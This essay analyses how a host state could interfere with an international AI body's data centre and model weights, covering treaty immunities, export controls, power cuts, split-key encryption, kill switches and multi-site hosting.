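Data centres are easier to divide than a particle accelerator. If a European laboratory had similar machines in four countries and one host cut the power, the other three sites could carry on, provided that no single training run needed all four. The most important question about hosting is whether the chips would be in one country or several, and the name "CERN for AI" doesn't settle it. A laboratory that concentrated its chips in one place for efficiency would depend on one government, much as ITER depends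 on France.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that middle powers pool their resources to build advanced AI together instead of depending on the United States or China. Middle powers here are countries with money and talent but no AI industry to match the American or Chinese ones. The plan would remove the danger that worries MacAskill most, because the machines would not be in the United States.

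A joint project among middle powers would still depend on a host, since one of them would have to provide the land and electricity for each site. A medium-sized host has less to gain from keeping the project for itself, because it would need the other members' money and engineers to continue. The United States would also have some outside influence, because it could use export controls to slow a project that relied on American-designed chips.

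### A company with foreign shareholders

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and let people and governments around the world buy shares. The plan would not create an international organisation, and the companies would work within rules set by a government, in practice that of the country where they are based.

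The host's power is therefore part of the design, which makes the model easier to start than the others. The American companies that lead AI development already exist, and investors understand shares. A host government would keep full authority over its data centres and would not have to admit foreign officials to them. Foreign shareholders would receive part of the profits and, depending on their voting rights, have a say in the company's decisions.

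Foreign shareholders in an ordinary company would have much less protection against the host than the members of an international organisation. The company has no treaty immunities, so the host can demand its files, as the US Treasury did with SWIFT. The host can also tax the company heavily or forbid it to serve certain countries. Foreign shareholders could sue for compensation if the host took the company over, but money would be a poor substitute for a say in how AGI is used.

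A government hosting an AGI company could reassure foreign shareholders with a protected charter and a treaty with their governments, as Switzerland did for the Bank for International Settlements. To do so, the host would have to give up some of the freedom that makes Bostrom's model attractive to it.

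## What the rules would protect if one state held an AI body's compute and weights

No existing international AI body owns a large data centre, so only a hypothetical case can test how well the usual clauses would protect one. Suppose a group of states founds an AI body by treaty. Its only data centre is in member state H, the disks there hold the only copy of its model's weights, and a private company runs the building. The founders copy the General Convention into their treaty, replacing the UN's name with the body's.

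The founders of an AI body might well base its immunities on the UN's two immunity conventions. According to the Union of International Associations, the conventions have often served as models when a government invited a new organisation to set up its headquarters.

Section 30 would not work for every body. It sends disputes to the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, but only UN organs, and agencies that the General Assembly has authorised, may ask for one. A body outside the UN system, such as WAICO, would probably need an arbitration clause instead. The hypothetical body has General Assembly authorisation, so its legal position is better than that of many real organisations.

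### Are weights archives or property?

Section 3 of the United Nations convention protects "property and assets", and section 4 protects archives and "all documents belonging to it or held by it". Neither mentions data, so the body's lawyers would have to fit the weights into one category or the other.

The weights are expensive to produce and the body can license them to others, so they are assets in the ordinary sense. But in some legal systems information is not clearly property, and copying a file leaves the original in place. H could therefore argue that an official who copied the weights had confiscated nothing. The body would reply that section 3 also forbids searches and "any other form of interference", and that nobody can copy the file without searching the machine.

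The archives clause deals with copying better, because inviolability is meant to stop outsiders from reading documents. It also covers documents that the body holds but does not own, such as the weights of a model lent by a company. H's best answer is that archives record an organisation's work, whereas a model is a tool for doing it. The words "all documents" weaken that answer, and recent treaties such as the UK's with the European Forest Institute count computer programmes as archives.

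The body can rely on both clauses, and it would probably win on at least one. The founders could remove the doubt with one sentence defining weights, code and keys as archives, much as Estonia and Luxembourg did for everything in their server room. Without that definition, H's lawyers might borrow categories from domestic law. American export law, for instance, regulates "technology", and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech under the US Constitution. Such categories matter in H's courts but do not change what H promised in the treaty.

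### Whose servers are they?

The convention protects the body's property "by whomsoever held". If the body bought the chips, H may not requisition them, even if a private company's technicians look after them. If the company owns the chips and rents them to the body, H can inspect, tax or requisition them like any other machines on its soil.

The weights on a rented server would still be immune. In theory, H would have to let the body remove them before taking the machine, but in practice an official who takes the server also takes the weights stored on it.

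The building is less of a problem. A hall that only the AI body uses should count as its premises, whoever owns it, under the test in the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on Israel. It would be harder to argue that a few racks in a hall shared with other customers are the body's premises.

The company's engineers are not officials of the body, so a court could order one of them to reveal a password. The body might appoint the most important engineers as experts on mission, who have immunity from arrest and from lawsuits over their work for the organisation. H could object that keeping servers running is not a mission. H would also keep its ordinary power over the company, including its licences, bank accounts and other contracts.

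### A court order for the weights

Suppose a publisher claims that the body trained its model on stolen books and asks a court in H to order a copy of the weights for inspection. The convention protects the body best against this kind of action. Section 2 gives the body immunity from legal process, so the judge must dismiss the case unless the body waives it.

The publisher would then sue the operating company. The body would have to intervene and point out that the file is immune no matter who holds it. A judge who accepted this could end the case in weeks.

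If the judge refused, the body could turn to section 30. The UN used that procedure in August 1998 over lawsuits in Malaysia against one of its human rights experts. The International Court of Justice took almost nine months to answer. It held that national courts must decide quickly, before anything else, whether a defendant has immunity.

### Visas for engineers

Section 18 of the convention exempts the body's officials from immigration restrictions, but outside specialists have much weaker protection. If a chip manufacturer's repair team carries a certificate that it is travelling on the body's business, H must deal with its visa applications "as speedily as possible". The convention sets no deadline and does not require H to grant the visas.

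The harm would build up slowly. Staff abroad can do much of the software work remotely if the security rules allow it, but somebody has to be on site to replace failed parts. The body could hire engineers who already live in H, but they would depend on H for their residence permits or have families there. The body's only real remedy is negotiation, which can take months, as it did over the visa renewals of Russia's UN mission.

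### Export controls on weights and chips

The convention lifts restrictions on "articles imported or exported" by the organisation for its official use. That covers chips and a hard drive containing the weights, but it is doubtful whether it covers weights sent by cable. The body could also argue that sections 9 and 10 forbid censorship of its official communications and allow it to use codes, but H would answer that a trained model is not a communication.

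The clause is even less suited to people using the model from abroad. When a ministry in another member state asks the model a question, only the question and the answer cross the border. In June 2026 the United States treated this kind of access as an export.

In a letter on 12 June, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use them, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter arrived at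 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody within hours, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

The legal basis was questionable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) recounts that Anthropic chose to negotiate and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) counts 18 days without the models.

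Anthropic had no treaty immunity, but the AI body could argue that such an order was executive interference with its assets, which section 3 forbids, and that it could lawfully carry on. Even so, its operator and its internet provider would have to obey H. H could also restore access selectively. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for entities on an attached list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A host that drew up such a list for a shared project would decide which members benefited from it.

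Since then the United States has tightened its controls on chips and removed one control on weights. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 abolished the weights category that the Biden administration had created in January 2025, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Abolishing the category doesn't prevent another letter like Lutnick's, which relied on other powers.

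The same rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is a small number for an international AI project. A body that let Chinese companies use its machines could therefore lose its supply of new chips. The convention's exemption might not help, because it covers what the organisation itself imports or exports, and the chip seller would normally be the exporter.

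### A licence that never comes

The convention has no clause on building permits or safety approvals. A data centre needs permission for its power lines, generators and cooling water, and H can refuse or delay it. Section 3 forbids "administrative" interference with the body's property, but the body would first have to prove that H was using the permit as a pretext for interfering.

A planning committee might also refuse because voters are angry, without any instructions from the foreign ministry. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans' opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months.

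H could also demand a safety test before the body trained or released each new model. The IAEA's agreement with Kazakhstan limits this power by tying safety rules to the agency's published standards. AI has no equivalent standards that most governments accept, and Rasser complains that even the United States lacks a standard process for judging the security risks of advanced models. If H refused approval, the body could appeal or apply again, a process that took ITER well over a year.

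### A power cut

The General Convention also has no clause on electricity, though the 1947 Agreement between the UN and the United States has one. A body that copied only the convention would therefore lack one of the promises it needed most. If H cut the power, the body would have to argue that this was a form of interference with its property, and H would blame a shortage.

Backup generators would not last long. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts would burn something like 600,000 litres of diesel a day, or about 20 road tankers, which would have to use roads that H controls. The weights would survive on the disks, and a training run would lose only the work since its last saved copy, but nobody could use the model until the power came back. An advisory opinion would take months, while a friendly energy minister could restore the power in a day.

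### Pressure on the operator

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should use companies that provide computing power to help enforce AI safety rules. These companies could probably tell from the billing records and basic technical data they already hold whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one. They can also limit or cut off a customer's access. A host state in a dispute with an AI body could use the same abilities against it.

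The operator might even start the dispute by reporting a problem to the government. In the June 2026 case, the company that told the government about a way round Fable 5's safeguards was reportedly Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

American law gives an idea of what a host can demand from its own companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act lets the US government compel companies to accept defence contracts and control how they distribute materials, services and facilities. She suggests that the government might use the Act to take up so much computing power that nobody else could train an advanced model. She adds that it is contested whether such measures are feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

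Under a similar law, H could order the operator to give the army the chips it rents to the body. The convention protects the body's property from requisition, but these chips belong to the operator. The body could sue for breach of contract, and the operator would answer that the government had forced it. Finding another operator would take months, even if H had a willing one.

### Armed seizure

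Soldiers who entered the data centre would break the convention's clearest rule, that the premises are inviolable. The text has no exception for war or national security, so H would have almost no legal defence. The body could ask for an opinion under section 30 and would probably win, but H would still have the building.

The other members would have to respond by political means. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that countries could make a leading AI power share its weights by threatening war or withholding parts that chip factories need. Most members could not credibly threaten war. Withholding parts is more realistic for the few countries that make them, though it would work slowly.

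### Minutes against months

The delays and remedies for the seven actions compare roughly as follows. The times are estimates, except where a past case supplies a figure.

| Host action | Time until it takes effect | Likely remedy | Time the remedy takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court order | Weeks | Claim of immunity | Weeks, or about nine months through the International Court of Justice |
| Visa refusals | Weeks to months | Negotiation, local hiring | Months |
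| Export control | Hours | Negotiation | 18 days in June 2026 |
| Licence refusal | Months | Appeal or new application | Months to years |
| Power cut | Seconds, or days with generators | Negotiation | Days to months |
| Pressure on the operator | Hours to days | New operator | Months or longer |
| Armed seizure | Minutes to hours | Advisory opinion, pressure from members | Months, with no certain result |

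Copying the weights could be quicker than almost all of these. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, if each parameter needs two bytes. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second can copy that in about 27 minutes. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and would take about 75 minutes at the same precision and speed.

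In 1988 the International Court of Justice took 55 days just to conclude that the United States had to arbitrate the dispute over the PLO mission. The same link could transfer the one-trillion-parameter model nearly 3,000 times in that period.

A thief would not always reach the connection's full speed, and the body could slow the theft by installing a slower connection. At 100 megabits a second, copying the weights would take about 44 hours. That would help against a hacker abroad, but officials inside the building could copy the weights directly to a drive.

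If H copies the weights, no later ruling can undo it. H can give back a building or pay for a broken door, but if it promises to delete its copy, nobody can be sure that it has. If someone publishes the weights, the developer loses all control over them (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

Fast copying also helps the body, which could send its weights abroad in half an hour if it had warning, an open connection and somewhere to put them. It would do better to store a second copy in another member state from the start. The body would have to encrypt this copy, but storing it would cost almost nothing compared with training. If H then took away the machines, the body would still have its model.

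### Splitting the key

A split key divides the power to decrypt the weights among several holders. In the proposal that William MacAskill wrote for Forethought, unlocking the weights takes six of the nine founding members, so any four can prevent it.

In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method that relies on the number of points needed to fix a curve. Two points fix a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through one point. A curve of degree five needs six points. The body chooses a degree-five curve that crosses the vertical axis at the key, and gives each founder a different point elsewhere on it. Six founders can together work out the curve and read off the key. In the real version, which uses a special arithmetic on whole numbers, five founders who pool their points learn nothing about the key.

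Each share is as big as the secret, so splitting the 2-terabyte file directly would give every founder a 2-terabyte share to guard. It is easier to encrypt the file with a 32-byte key and split only the key. The founders can then store the encrypted file on servers in several countries, including H. If H seized the file, it couldn't read it because it would have only one share of the key.

Like any encrypted data, the weights are safer in storage than in use. Six founders have to unlock them before the body can run the model, and from then on readable weights are in the memory of machines on H's territory. Training is riskier, because it changes the weights constantly and can go on for months. If the body served its members all day, its weights would hardly ever be locked.

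Chips that encrypt their memory would make reading the weights harder, though they would not stop H from using a model already running. The body could also set its machines to wipe their memory if someone opened them or cut the power. H would then need five other founders to start the model again. But once six shares are combined, anyone who recorded the full key can use it later, so the body would have to re-encrypt its stored copies with a new key.

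The two-thirds rule also makes the weights unusable if four founders lose their shares or withhold them during a quarrel over the budget. A lower threshold reduces that danger but makes it easier for H to find enough partners. Somebody also has to create the key, and it would be unwise to do that on a computer in H's building.

### Kill switches

The kill switches in MacAskill's proposal could deny H a working system by disabling the chips, but the other founders would not have one either. To run the system again, they would have to find chips, electricity and a building elsewhere, and decrypt a stored copy of the weights if they had kept one.

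For that reason the switch is mainly a deterrent. It deters H most when H has few other advanced chips. A large AI power could copy the readable weights and run them in its own data centres, so destroying the body's chips afterwards would do it little harm.

The switch also has to work after H has cut the cables, when a command sent from abroad would not arrive. The chips could instead require a new signed permission from the founders every day and stop if none came. H could then use them for at most a day. But a broken cable or a successful cyberattack could also shut down the whole project, which is a serious drawback if hospitals or power grids might rely on it.

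MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept kill switches. He mentions a milder idea from Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. How much this would deter a seizure depends on the fractions. MacAskill's plan gives the United States a 52 per cent stake and the other eight founders 15 per cent together. If the founders' chips were divided in proportion to these stakes, the eight would own about 22 per cent of them and the United States about 78 per cent.

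*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* combines a monitored international system for advanced AI with off-switches that states can use collectively. It also allows a single state to intervene in extreme cases. Such a threat might make a host hesitate, but it could also start the kind of conflict that an international project should prevent.

### More than one site

Dividing the computing power among several countries protects the body against a power cut or a seizure in one of them. The cost depends on how much spare capacity the body wants. If it wants to keep full capacity after losing any one site, two equal sites must each be able to do all the work, so it pays for twice the computing power it needs. With four equal sites, each must be able to do a third of the work, so it pays for a third more than it needs.

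The weights become harder to keep secret as more sites run the model, because each site's machines hold them in readable form. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has an independent 5 per cent chance of a leak over some period. Nobody knows the real figure.

| Equal sites | Capacity to buy, as a share of what the body needs | Chance that at least one site leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot survive the loss | 5% |
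| 2 | 200% | 10% |
| 3 | 150% | 14% |
| 4 | 133% | 19% |
| 5 | 125% | 23% |

Having more sites makes it cheaper to guard against a shutdown but makes theft of the weights more likely. A body should have three or four sites if it mainly fears a shutdown. If it mainly fears theft, it should run its model at as few sites as possible and store encrypted copies elsewhere.

Training is hard to split between countries, because the machines have to exchange results constantly and distance slows the exchange. The body might train its models in one country and run the finished ones in several. It would still depend on one host during training, when the newest and most valuable weights exist only there.

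Adding sites also doesn't remove the power of the state that controls the chips. The American rule of November 2026 places obligations on companies that possess covered chips after export, including those outside the United States, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so dividing one site into four would not bring a body under the limit.

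### Would a host with a large stake restrain itself?

Arguably, these rules matter little if the host has enough to lose. A state that owns half of a successful project earns half of its profits. The benefits that MacAskill hopes would bring the United States into his project should also give it reasons not to wreck the project later.

Satellite navigation supports the argument that a host drives customers away when it uses its control, or just keeps the option to. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, Russia revived its own system and China built another, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. After the June 2026 order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

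The order gives mixed evidence on whether a host's own interests restrain it. Rozenshtein thought the US government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and the ban's end after 18 days fits that view. But those interests did not stop the government from imposing the ban. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A department focused on one security problem may therefore act even when the country has a great deal to lose.

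If H owns 52 per cent of the project, seizing it gains H at most the other 48 per cent. H should hold back as long as it expects to lose more than that through retaliation and lost cooperation. With a larger stake, H would gain less from seizure, but the other members would also have less to defend.

The 48 per cent is worth more as the project's value grows, but the other members' ability to retaliate may not grow with it. For a project worth $100 billion, they would have to threaten H with losses of more than $48 billion, which a group of rich trading partners could do. If the project were about to produce AI that gave its owner a decisive military advantage, the possibility MacAskill worries about, there might be no trade sanction large enough. H might also expect that advantage to protect it from any retaliation.
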